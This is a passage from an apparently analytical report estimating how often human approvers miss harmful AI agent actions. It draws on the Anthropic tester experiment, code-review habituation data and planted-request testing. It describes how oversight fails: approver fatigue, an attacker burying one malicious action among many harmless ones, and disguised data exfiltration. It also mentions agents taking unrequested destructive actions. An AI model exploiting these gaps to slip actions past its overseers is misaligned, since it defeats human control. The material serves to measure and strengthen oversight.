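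Swain and Guttmann estimate that, in routine nuclear inspections, someone who walks the same route each day becomes less likely over time to recognize that an item is in the wrong state. If the person passed it yesterday without noticing anything odd, it will probably look normal today. Similarly, an approver who has allowed a slightly risky command several times may come to see it as normal.

In search experiments with rare targets, people sometimes press "no target" out of habit and immediately realize their mistake. When experimenters let them correct their last answer, they catch many of these errors. An approver who clicks "allow" too quickly may also realize the mistake, but only after the agent has deleted files.

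The simplest way to include habituation is to raise w, the share of harmful requests that people allow without looking. If the miss rate when they do look is 0.45, and habituation raises w from 0.1 to 0.5, the overall miss rate rises from about 0.51 to 0.73. A team could estimate w from the share of prompts that people answer faster than anyone could read them. That estimate would be too high if people slow down for unfamiliar or destructive commands, as many practitioners say they do.

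In at least one study of agent approvals, people caught a smaller share of harmful actions after 50 prompts. Counting prompts can't separate the effects of fatigue, habituation and a growing belief that nothing harmful was coming, because all three increase together.

### A simulation of approver load

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to ask whether sending *more* actions to an approver could make an agent less safe. A software guard gives each of 125 proposed actions a risk score, allows those below a cut-off and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability, r, depends on how many requests they have already reviewed, ℓ:

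r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the person's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to miss dangerous actions. Each review beyond C lowers their reliability by two percentage points, until they catch only 20% of dangerous actions. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 80% at the 35th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

Turan tried three capacities and looked for the cut-off that let the fewest dangerous actions through. The risk reduction factors in brackets are relative to having no guard or approver, with all dangerous actions counted as equally harmful.

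| Capacity C | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% (1.8) | 69% (1.4) |
| 25 | 64% | 42% (2.4) | 57% (1.8) |
| 50 | 72% | 22% (4.5) | 39% (2.6) |

At every capacity, reviewing all actions was worse than reviewing about two-thirds of them. However, Turan assumed the fatigue curve's shape, slope and floor without fitting them to anyone's behaviour. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way.

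There are other reasons not to borrow the numbers. About two-thirds of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, so the numbers don't reflect the effect of rarity. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, unlike any real approver, and never recovers from fatigue. The breast-screening experts read up to 200 cases in a row without detecting fewer cancers, so a capacity of 10, 25 or 50 can't apply to all expert review.

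The trade-off between coverage (q) and catch rate (c) doesn't depend on Turan's curve. The approval step removes a share q × c of the risk, so extra prompts help only if they increase that product. If a team raises q from 0.6 to 0.9, it gains as long as c falls by less than a third. If c fell from 0.50 to 0.30, the share of risk removed would drop from 30% to 27%, and the team would do better with fewer prompts.

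An attacker could exploit the same trade-off by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25 and a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. With a guard that sent only 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100. This result also depends on the assumed curve, but it is a reason to be careful with average miss rates when an attacker can control the number of prompts.

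### Avoiding double counting

Whether to correct the starting miss rate depends on where it came from. The nuclear handbook's values for routine checks describe people checking work that is usually right, so they probably already include much of the effect of rarity. A rate from an experiment where half the requests were harmful doesn't include that effect. A rate measured on a team's own approvers, during normal work and with realistically rare harmful requests, already includes all the effects covered in this section as well as dependence, so it needs no correction for any of them.

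Dependence is the hardest to keep separate from rarity, because approvers trust an agent partly because harmful requests are rare. It helps to distinguish the influence of the agent's present request from that of its record. Missing a danger because the explanation on the screen is persuasive counts as dependence, while missing it because the last 500 requests were fine counts as rarity. An assessor who chose high dependence because "the agent is nearly always right" has already counted rarity.

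The chatbot experiments by Shaw and Nave mostly measure how much the answer in front of a person influences them, since the chatbot was wrong about half the time. It is therefore reasonable to use a dependence value from these experiments together with a correction for rarity. THERP also keeps the two adjustments separate. Swain and Guttmann include their vigilance curve among the working conditions that change a person's basic error rate, and cover dependence in a separate chapter.

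When the overlap is unclear, the assessor can calculate the result with and without the extra correction. Take an approver with d′ = 2 who would miss 16% of harmful requests if half of all requests were harmful:

| Correction | Miss rate | Factor at q = 0.6 | Factor at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Rarity only (refuses 3% of safe requests) | 0.45 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| High dependence only | 0.58 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
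| Rarity, then high dependence | 0.73 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

If the two effects overlap, the answer should lie between the last two rows. At a coverage of 0.6, that is a factor of 1.2 to 1.3, so any double counting would change the result far less than leaving out both corrections.

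## Comparing the estimate with measured approvals of agent actions

The methods so far suggest that a developer who allows an agent's commands one at a time will miss between half and three-quarters of the harmful ones. The lower figure is the nuclear handbook's value for one member of a two-person team checking the other. The higher figure, 73%, is an estimate for a fairly able approver, corrected for rarity and then for high dependence. Both use numbers from other kinds of work. When Anthropic tested more than a thousand people on a dangerous command, the participants missed it 86% of the time.

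### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

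Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, which is 13.6%. The 95% interval is

0.136 ± 1.96 × √(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053)

or about 11.5% to 15.7%. This allows for chance, but not for any flaw in the design. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The table converts these rates into risk reduction factors for actions that wait for approval, assuming that a refusal stops the harm.

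| Testers | Catch rate | Miss rate | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.6% | 86.4% | 1.16 |
| Early in a session | 17% | 83% | 1.20 |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | 95% | 1.05 |

Even at the top of the interval, the overall factor is only 1.19.

Anthropic doesn't give the sizes of the early and late groups, but the overall rate limits the size of the late one. If no group refused more than 17% of the time, the late group included at most 28% of the testers, or about 300 people. At a 5% refusal rate, 300 people would have refused about 15 times, and the 95% interval for that rate would be roughly 2.5% to 7.5%. So unless the late group was far smaller, the difference between 17% and 5% is too large to be chance.

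The late refusal rate is also close to the rate at which people refuse prompts in general. Claude Code users refuse 3% of their prompts, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. If the testers had similar habits, then by the end of a long session they refused a clearly dangerous command hardly more often than an ordinary one. Anthropic didn't report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts, so we can't tell how much of the 13.6% came from recognizing the danger.

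### Why people missed more than the estimate predicted

The measured miss rate of 0.864 is inside the handbook's range for a two-person team, but that range runs from 0.1 to 1, so almost any result would be. THERP's formula for dependence gives a more useful comparison. Solving it for d, with a basic error rate p of 0.1, gives

d = (0.864 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.85

The testers were therefore about 85% of the way from independence to complete dependence, well above the 50% that counts as high dependence in THERP. The choice of p makes little difference, since raising it to 0.3 lowers d only to 0.81.

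A browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock provides some support for a p of about 0.1. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the results of over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk. That rate is probably too low for someone who isn't on the alert. Players knew that some commands would be threats, and about a third were. They also refused a harmless, routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. Still, people who are looking for threats evidently recognize most obviously destructive commands. Anthropic's testers missed about seven times as many, and a lack of knowledge seems unlikely to be the main reason.

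The 0.85 covers every difference between a person judging a command on its own and a tester clicking through a session, so it isn't a measure of how much the testers trusted the agent. Some testers may have read the command and assumed that the agent had a good reason for it. Others had probably stopped reading prompts, and some may have understood the danger and not cared, because nothing of theirs was at risk. The rarity of dangerous prompts is also part of the difference, since each session contained only one.

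The early and late rates help a little to separate these causes. With p at 0.1, d was 0.81 early in a session and 0.94 late, so most of the effect was present before the session had much time to tire testers. But that early effect could still come from a habit of clicking "allow" in other software, or from the low stakes, which applied throughout.

A d of 0.85 would also result if 85% of testers approved without looking and the rest caught nine in ten dangerous commands. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, however, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully. If they do, and if they recognize destructive commands as often as the game's players did, they alone would bring the catch rate to about 42%, three times what Anthropic measured. Practitioners probably overrate their own care to some extent, and are probably also somewhat more careful with their own projects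 than the testers were with someone else's.

### How the design could have biased the rate

The low stakes are the best reason to think that 13.6% underestimates the figure for real work. Testers weren't working on their own projects, and a tester who assumed the study's machine was disposable could reasonably approve a command to wipe it. Some of the 910 approvals may therefore be decisions that the same people would not make at work.

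Knowing about the evaluation could raise or lower the rate. People usually take more care when someone is watching, which would make 13.6% too high. But testers who thought they were being graded on their coding had a reason to get through the prompts quickly, which would make it too low.

The choice of command probably made the rate too high to apply to most other dangers. The command was clearly dangerous as written, whereas many harmful requests look routine. It also replaced an unrelated prompt, so a careful reader could notice that it had nothing to do with the work in progress. A harmful command that results from the agent's own mistake usually fits that work better. However, the agent's earlier messages would have led testers to expect something harmless, which may have reassured those who followed the conversation and only glanced at the prompt.

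All the sessions involved coding, so the result may not apply to a finance clerk approving payments, who sees fewer requests and would have to explain approving a bad one to a manager. That clerk could well do better, but nobody has measured it.

It is unclear whether Anthropic randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. Each tester saw only one, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. If the dangerous prompt appeared after a fixed number of minutes, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be the fastest clickers, and they might have approved the command just as readily at the start. The comparison would then exaggerate the effect of a long session. The overall rate of 13.6% also depends on position, so it is too high for real sessions if they tend to be longer than the testers' sessions.

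Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and a low human catch rate supports that change. Simon Willison, a software developer who interviewed two of the company's staff at a conference, reports that one of them, Cat Wu, described the conclusion before the data came out. Wu said the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer" and promised to publish evaluations in the coming weeks. The numbers may still be right, and an outside vendor recorded the answers. But Anthropic helped choose the setting and decided which results to report, and those choices are more likely to have lowered the human catch rate than raised it.

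Anthropic's other statements are more favourable to human review. In March 2026, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. These statements are consistent with the experiment if a minority of approvers are careful.

Developers working on their own code probably catch more than 13.6% of plainly destructive commands. Even if they catch three times as many, or 41%, approval reduces the risk from covered actions by a factor of only 1.7. For dangers that are harder to see, 13.6% may be too high.

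### What approvals in everyday use can show

Records of real use avoid artificial stakes, but they don't show which requests were harmful. Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 figure and 97% according to its August figure. If users' ability to recognize danger stayed the same, this drop in refusals from 7% to 3% would mean they caught a much smaller share of harmful requests. An approver with a sensitivity d′ of 1.26, the value estimated earlier from Hossain and colleagues' experiment, would catch 41% of harmful requests when refusing 7% of safe ones, and 27% when refusing 3%.

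However, the models also changed during those months, and a better agent proposes fewer actions that people would refuse. The users who kept manual approval after auto mode appeared may differ from those who switched. Anthropic may also have counted prompts differently in the two reports. Allow rules should, if anything, have lowered the approval rate, because they remove routine prompts and leave a riskier mix.

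The higher refusal rate for plans, 39% compared with 3% for single permissions, is no easier to interpret. Many of those refusals are unrelated to danger, and refusing a plan has little downside because the agent hasn't started yet.

#### Reviewers who approve more as they go

Code review offers a longer record of the same people making similar decisions. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who wrote 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests, which are proposed code changes that maintainers can accept or send back, over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Meanwhile, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

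Yu and colleagues checked some obvious explanations for the rise in approval rates. The proposed changes didn't get smaller over time. Approval of code written by humans in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these findings best.

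The study also had no measure of whether the agents' code improved, and all four of the main agents received updates during 2025. Better code would raise approvals and reduce comments, because there would be less to criticize. The fall in comments is therefore weaker evidence of habituation than it first appears. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this probably reflects a growing backlog, since that time includes waiting for a reviewer. None of these figures is a catch rate, but they show that approval patterns change considerably within months, so a rate measured once may not hold for long.

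#### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a reversible change to local files, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. A harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

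This comparison can't give a catch rate, because it counts the harm that got through but not the harm that approvers stopped. For example, serious harm in 63 of 1,000 flagged manual sessions is a rate of 6.3%. The catch rate would be zero if approvers had refused nothing harmful and about 50% if they had prevented serious harm in another 63 sessions, but the 6.3% would be the same in both cases.

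The percentages also don't show which mode is safer overall, because they are shares of *flagged* sessions and the systems may flag the two kinds at different rates. Suppose they flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, which could happen if longer sessions attract more flags. Then about 6 in 10,000 manual sessions and 7 in 10,000 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Users at that time also chose their own mode, and people working on live systems may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier.

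If the two groups of sessions had been otherwise alike, and all harmful actions had gone through one of the two checks, the amounts of harm would differ by the ratio of the miss rates. That ratio was 0.864 / 0.11, or almost 8, in the tester experiment, but the ratio of harm among the flagged sessions was only 2.6. Real users may catch more than the testers did. But the ratio would also shrink if neither check examined some of the harm, or if the automated reviewer missed more in real use than in the experiment, so the difference is at most a hint that real users catch more.

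### Other experiments on people supervising agents

Anthropic's testers did worse than the participants in most other experiments, partly because those participants had more reason to expect trouble. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment in which people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved each action separately let through 40% of the actions that overreached, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

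One action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, raised the average. Participants approved it 88% of the time, and many of them probably welcomed it. They approved 32% of the other overreaching actions, and the lowest rate was 21%, for a public post saying that the user was travelling. Part of the 40% average is therefore consent, so an assessor who cares only about harmful actions could reasonably use a lower miss rate.

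But people also approved things they had said they didn't want. Another group in the same experiment first set standing rules for each category of action, and most chose to have the assistant ask. Before the simulated day began, everyone had also said whether the assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. When the assistant asked this group about an overreaching action they had marked "never", they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. This measures error better than the overall rate does, because each person supplied their own standard. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, though.

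#### Errors that take work to find

In the browser game, the miss rate depended heavily on the type of danger. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 33.4% of those that sent data out or ran untrusted code and 35% of those that read files such as stored passwords. They most often missed "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project's settings file defines under that name. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server. These players chose to play and may have played more than once, so the absolute rates are less informative than the differences between commands.

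Finding a fault in finished code is harder still. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who could program in Python complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the built-in tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, a miss rate of 0.61, compared with 0.47 for the software inspectors described earlier. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

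Participants usually didn't realize they had failed. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though part of the difference arises because finding a defect creates more work.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, lets users take over and asks before irreversible actions. Twelve employees of a technology company used it for three set tasks. Of the 31 attempts that didn't hit technical trouble or run out of time, 16 ended with a wrong result. On one task, calculating how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 results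 were wrong. In a later study with 12 people, a redesigned display helped them find errors faster but barely improved their accuracy, and it made them more confident in the agent when they missed something. With so few people, these results are only suggestive.

#### Being on guard

People seem to pay closer attention after a recent failure, but not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, some tasks had a defect that made the tests fail visibly. When the next task had a hidden defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The groups are tiny and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

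People notice very little without such a warning. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people ordinary tasks to do with an agent, such as choosing the best job applicant, after an attacker had tampered with the agent or its information. They then asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6% had noticed something when the sole warning was a notice at the start, compared with 20% when a reminder appeared beside each of the agent's answers and 25% when an alert interrupted the work. Every task contained an attack, so the rates weren't low because attacks were rare. Participants had no reason to expect one. The 8.6% figure isn't a catch rate, since nobody asked participants to approve or refuse a particular action, but it suggests that people could miss a disguised attack about as often as the testers missed an undisguised command.

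#### Putting the rates on the same footing

The next table lists the experiments that give a usable miss rate. The factors apply only if every harmful action waits for approval and every refusal stops the action.

| Experiment | What people had to catch | How common it was | Miss rate | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | One prompt per session | 0.86 | 1.2 |
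| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in finished code | A third of tasks | 0.61 | 1.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | A request that breaks the user's limits | Half of requests | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, each action approved separately | An action beyond the user's request | 7 of 18 actions | 0.40 | 2.5 |
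| scalex.dev | Commands that pose a threat | About a third of commands | 0.34 | 3.0 |

Anthropic's testers missed the danger most often, although it was perhaps the easiest to recognize. Their experiment was also the only one in which the danger was rare. The tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to rarity, but correcting for it brings the results closer together.

Two of the other experiments report how often people refused legitimate requests, so the signal detection formulas apply. In the simulated day, participants refused about 6% of the actions the user had asked for and 60% of the overreaching ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. If the same people refused only 3% of safe requests, as Claude Code users do, they would catch about 47% of the overreaching actions. The same adjustment to Hossain and colleagues' experiment gives 27%. These two figures and Anthropic's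 14% are estimates of the catch rate under roughly realistic conditions.

| Catch rate | Factor at q = 0.6 | Factor at q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| 27% | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 47% | 1.39 | 1.8 |

The earlier worked estimate, a miss rate of 0.73, matches the middle row. The match is partly luck, because the estimate relied on an assumed d′ of 2 and a judgement about dependence. Across the three rows, the approval step removes 8% to 28% of the risk at a coverage of 0.6, and 13% to 45% at a coverage of 0.95.

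## Testing an approval step with planted harmful requests

These catch rates all come from other teams' people, tools and work. A team can measure its own rate by mixing planted requests into normal work. The planted requests look harmful, but the software won't carry them out even if an approver allows them. The share of planted requests that approvers allow is the miss rate, m.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used this design, and others have proposed it for everyday use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how banks could document their agents' limits, suggests periodically sending reviewers incorrect proposals that the software intercepts. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" as one option, in which reviewers who disagree with an AI get deliberately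 misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

### Running the test

1. Choose the kinds of harm. The event tree shows which ones carry the most expected cost and trigger a prompt in time. A harm that never triggers a prompt needs no test, because no approver can refuse it.
2. Write several requests for each kind, based on past incidents and near misses. They should look like the agent's usual requests, including the explanation beside them.
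3. Block execution, and try the block on harmless commands first.
4. Insert the requests at random points in normal work, rarely enough that approvers don't come to expect them.
5. Record the decision, the time between the prompt appearing and the answer, the approver, the kind of harm, and how many prompts the approver had already answered that session.
6. Debrief the approvers, and ask those who allowed a request why they did.

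The hardest part is probably making the planted requests realistic. One way to do this is to alter a genuine request. If the agent is about to clear a project's build folder, the planted request can name the parent folder instead, which also holds the source code. The tool, timing and explanation still fit the work in progress, as they would if the agent had made the mistake itself.

The software has to cancel the planted command and also discard any click on "always allow", which could otherwise create a real standing permission. The planted text has to stay out of the agent's record of the session, or the agent may act on it later. An approver may also call the security team about the request, so somebody who knows about the test should be available to stop a false alarm.

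The team should also record how often approvers refuse ordinary requests during the test. In scalex.dev's browser game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

### How many requests to plant

If the true miss rate is m, the chance that approvers catch all n planted requests is (1 − m)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that m is below 10%, the team needs enough requests that a miss rate of 10% would produce a clean result no more than 5% of the time:

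0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4

That makes 29 requests. For a miss rate below 1%, the same calculation with 0.99 gives 298.1, or 299 requests.

If approvers miss k of the requests, the calculation uses the chance of k or fewer misses, which is the sum of

C(n, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

for i from 0 to k, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i requests out of n. The table gives the smallest n that keeps this chance at or below 5%.

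| Misses | m below 20% | m below 10% | m below 5% | m below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 22 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 37 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

A few misses greatly weaken the result of a small test. If reviewers miss one of 29 planted requests, the team can only claim a miss rate below about 15%. Two misses raise that limit to 20%, and three raise it to 25%.

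The team has to set the number of requests before the test starts. If it starts a new run of 29 after every miss, it will eventually get a run with no misses, even with approvers who miss 10% of harmful requests.

Showing that an approval step is bad takes far fewer planted requests than showing that it is good. If approvers miss all of the first five planted requests, m is above about 55% with 95% confidence, because a lower rate would produce five straight misses less than 5% of the time. Given the miss rates in the published experiments, many teams could learn most of what they need from a small test. If approvers miss 15 of 29 requests, the 95% interval for m runs from roughly 34% to 69%. That interval is wide, but with coverage of 0.6 it puts the risk reduction factor between 1.2 and 1.6, well below the ceiling of 2.5.

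The largest tests also add little when coverage is low. Going from 29 clean results to 299 raises the factor a team can claim from 2.2 to 2.5 if coverage is 0.6, and from 6.9 to 17 if coverage is 0.95. If one request in 100 is planted, delivering 299 of them also takes nearly 30,000 prompts.

All of these figures assume independent decisions, but one careless person will miss many requests, and one badly written request will fool many people. Hossain and colleagues allowed for both in their analysis because treating their 960 decisions as independent would have overstated its precision. A rough correction for repeated approvers is

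effective n = n / (1 + (j − 1) × ρ)

where j is the number of planted requests per approver and ρ is the correlation between one approver's decisions. If ten approvers get ten requests each and ρ is 0.2, the 100 requests are worth about 36 independent ones. This matters when the team wants to generalize to approvers it hasn't tested. If it has only three approvers and tests all of them, it can skip the correction for people, though not the one for reused requests.

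### Splitting the results

An overall miss rate depends on the mix of requests the team planted. Suppose a team plants 80 deletions and 20 data leaks, and its approvers miss 4 deletions (5%) and 12 leaks (60%). The overall miss rate is 16%. But if leaks account for half of the expected harm and deletions for the other half, the risk formula should use 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.60, or 32.5%. With full coverage, the factor by which approval reduces risk is then 3.1, not 6.3.

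Categories of planted requests may need to be narrower than "deletions" and "leaks". In the scalex.dev game, players missed 52.5% of the attacks hidden behind a familiar script name, compared with 28.4% of the other attacks that sent data out or ran untrusted code. A test with only the second type would have shown a much lower miss rate, even though both types seem to pose the same danger.

Results should be split by position in the session, because a rate measured on the first few prompts may not hold after a hundred. Players in the game improved over their first few commands and got worse towards the end, though they were also running out of time by then. Each approver should get planted requests at random points, some early and some late. Otherwise the late results may come mainly from people who click quickly.

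Differences between approvers can be just as large. In the game, 7% of players approved every request, while over a third caught every harmful one. If most of a company's risky requests go to one person, that person's miss rate matters more than the team's average.

A team shouldn't rank its approvers on a handful of planted harmful requests each. An approver who misses 20% of harmful requests in the long run will miss at least four out of ten about 12% of the time. In a team of ten such approvers, there is a 72% chance that at least one will appear at least twice as bad as they are.

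Each group of requests analyzed separately also needs its own sample. Supporting a claim that the miss rate is below 10% for each of four kinds of harm takes at least 4 × 29 = 116 requests, so it makes sense to start with the two or three kinds that account for most of the expected damage.

### What airports learned from projecting fake threats

Airport security has run this kind of test on a far larger scale. Threat image projection adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and immediately learn whether it was a projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of results from a European airport in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The system showed 1,199,838 projections to 728 screeners, adding a threat to 2.9% of bags.

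The airport also regularly sent testers through the checkpoint with real prohibited items. In 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners found the item 79% of the time, a lower rate than for the projected images. Buser and colleagues think some projections are unrealistically easy. They cite earlier research in which screeners judged about a third of the images at one airport to look unrealistic.

Planted requests could have the same flaw, which would make the measured miss rate too low. Still, screeners with higher projection scores did better on covert tests, with each increase of one standard deviation raising the odds of passing by nearly half. So planted requests are probably better for comparing approvers, or one quarter with the next, than for measuring the exact miss rate on real dangers.

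Scores at the airport rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved and perhaps because they had seen the same images before. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it became harder to tell them apart. At first, a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, required 93 projections per screener. By the last half-year, it required 189. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when scores have consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 projections on average, and few approvers will ever see that many planted requests.

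They also advise airports to replace the easiest images once the average hit rate nears 90%. A team that does this with its planted requests should keep some of them unchanged, or its approvers will appear to get worse because the test got harder.

Someone outside the team should write and schedule the planted requests, because approvers may recognize a teammate's test or hear about it beforehand. American airports had trouble keeping their screening tests secret. According to *Aviation Security*, a report by the US federal audit office, GAO, the Transportation Security Administration hired a contractor to repeat covert tests at 40 airports where local staff had been running them. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. Officials suspected that screeners had been recognizing the local testers, and staff at 7 of the 10 airports the auditors contacted said it was hard to find people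 the screeners wouldn't know.

The auditors also found that nearly 14% of airports reported no projection data in fiscal year 2013. The agency blamed new X-ray machines whose software was incompatible with the projections. GAO later recorded that the agency issued new procedures for collecting the data in October 2016. An update to an agent's approval screen could similarly break a test without anyone noticing. Checking how many planted requests actually appeared each month would reveal the problem.

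### How testing changes the miss rate

Approvers who know about a test check requests more carefully, and planting also makes harmful requests more common. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful and the team plants one in 100, harmful requests become 11 times as frequent. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, which is one reason airports project images of fake threats into X-ray scans.

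Testers can correct for this using the refusal rate for ordinary requests. Suppose approvers refused 3% of ordinary requests before the test. During the test they refuse 8% of them and catch 70% of the planted ones. The signal detection formulas then give a sensitivity d′ of about 1.9. At the old refusal rate of 3%, the same approvers would have caught about 52% of the planted requests. This corrects for approvers becoming more suspicious, but not for them reading more carefully, which would raise d′.

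A team that keeps planting harmful requests indefinitely doesn't need the correction, because its approvers handle real requests under the same conditions as the test. The team can claim the measured rate only while the planting continues.

Keeping the tests completely secret would make staff less likely to change their behaviour because of them, but secrecy is hard to reconcile with treating staff fairly. Hsu and colleagues say that such tests need labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff that some requests are planted, but not when they will appear or what they look like. The screeners in the European study also knew that projections were used to monitor them.

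Immediate feedback also has a drawback. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system confirms that it contains no projection. An approver who learns that a suspicious request wasn't a test might likewise relax and allow it. Debriefing approvers only at the end of the test avoids this.

It is still unknown how well any of this predicts behaviour in a real emergency. Hsu and colleagues list it among their open research questions.

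### When people disagree about what is harmful

Scoring this kind of test requires deciding which requests should be denied, and people may disagree about that. In the scalex.dev game, 45.9% of players allowed the agent to read a file of personal terminal settings. Some developers keep passwords in that file and others keep nothing sensitive there, so either allowing or denying the request can be right.

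Turan measured this kind of disagreement on the 125 agent actions used in the approver-load simulation. Three simulated reviewers, played by a language model, labelled each action as safe, needing approval or blocked. One was cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.52. The formula is

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

where A is the share of reviewer pairs that agree, averaged over all actions, and E is the share that would agree if everyone assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If the three labels had been equally common, E would be 1/3, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean that pairs agreed on 68% of actions.

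Most of the disagreement involved the pragmatic reviewer. The cautious and compliance reviewers had a kappa of 0.71 with each other, but only 0.42 and 0.47 with the pragmatic one. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so they must have disagreed on at least 42 actions, a third of the set.

These numbers can't measure how much real approvers disagree. Turan told the simulated reviewers to have different attitudes to risk, so some of the disagreement came from the instructions. Real colleagues might agree more because they know the same system, or less because each knows a different part of it. Turan also chose mostly hard cases, 54 of them deliberately ambiguous. A model labelling a list has no other work to finish, so its labels can't measure how often a busy person overlooks a danger they would recognize if they noticed it.

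Even so, disputed labels can spoil a small test. If the team wrongly marks one of 29 requests as harmful and approvers correctly allow it, the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 10% to 15%. To avoid this, several people who know the system should label each request independently before the test, and the main result should use only the requests that everyone calls harmful. Judging requests against a written rule, such as "send the auditor totals only", also reduces disagreement. Requests that everyone calls harmful are probably easier to catch, though, so the team should also plant some disputed ones and report those results separately.

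### Cheaper indicators

Teams that can't run planted tests, or that need something to monitor between them, can use the measures Hsu and colleagues list for evaluating human approval: decision time, edit rate, refusal rate, sampled review quality, and whether the prompt displays the affected resource and the consequences. What the prompt displays affects v, the share of harm whose prompts show the danger. The other four measures relate to the catch rate. Sampled re-review is probably the most informative of these, followed by decision time, edit rate and refusal rate.

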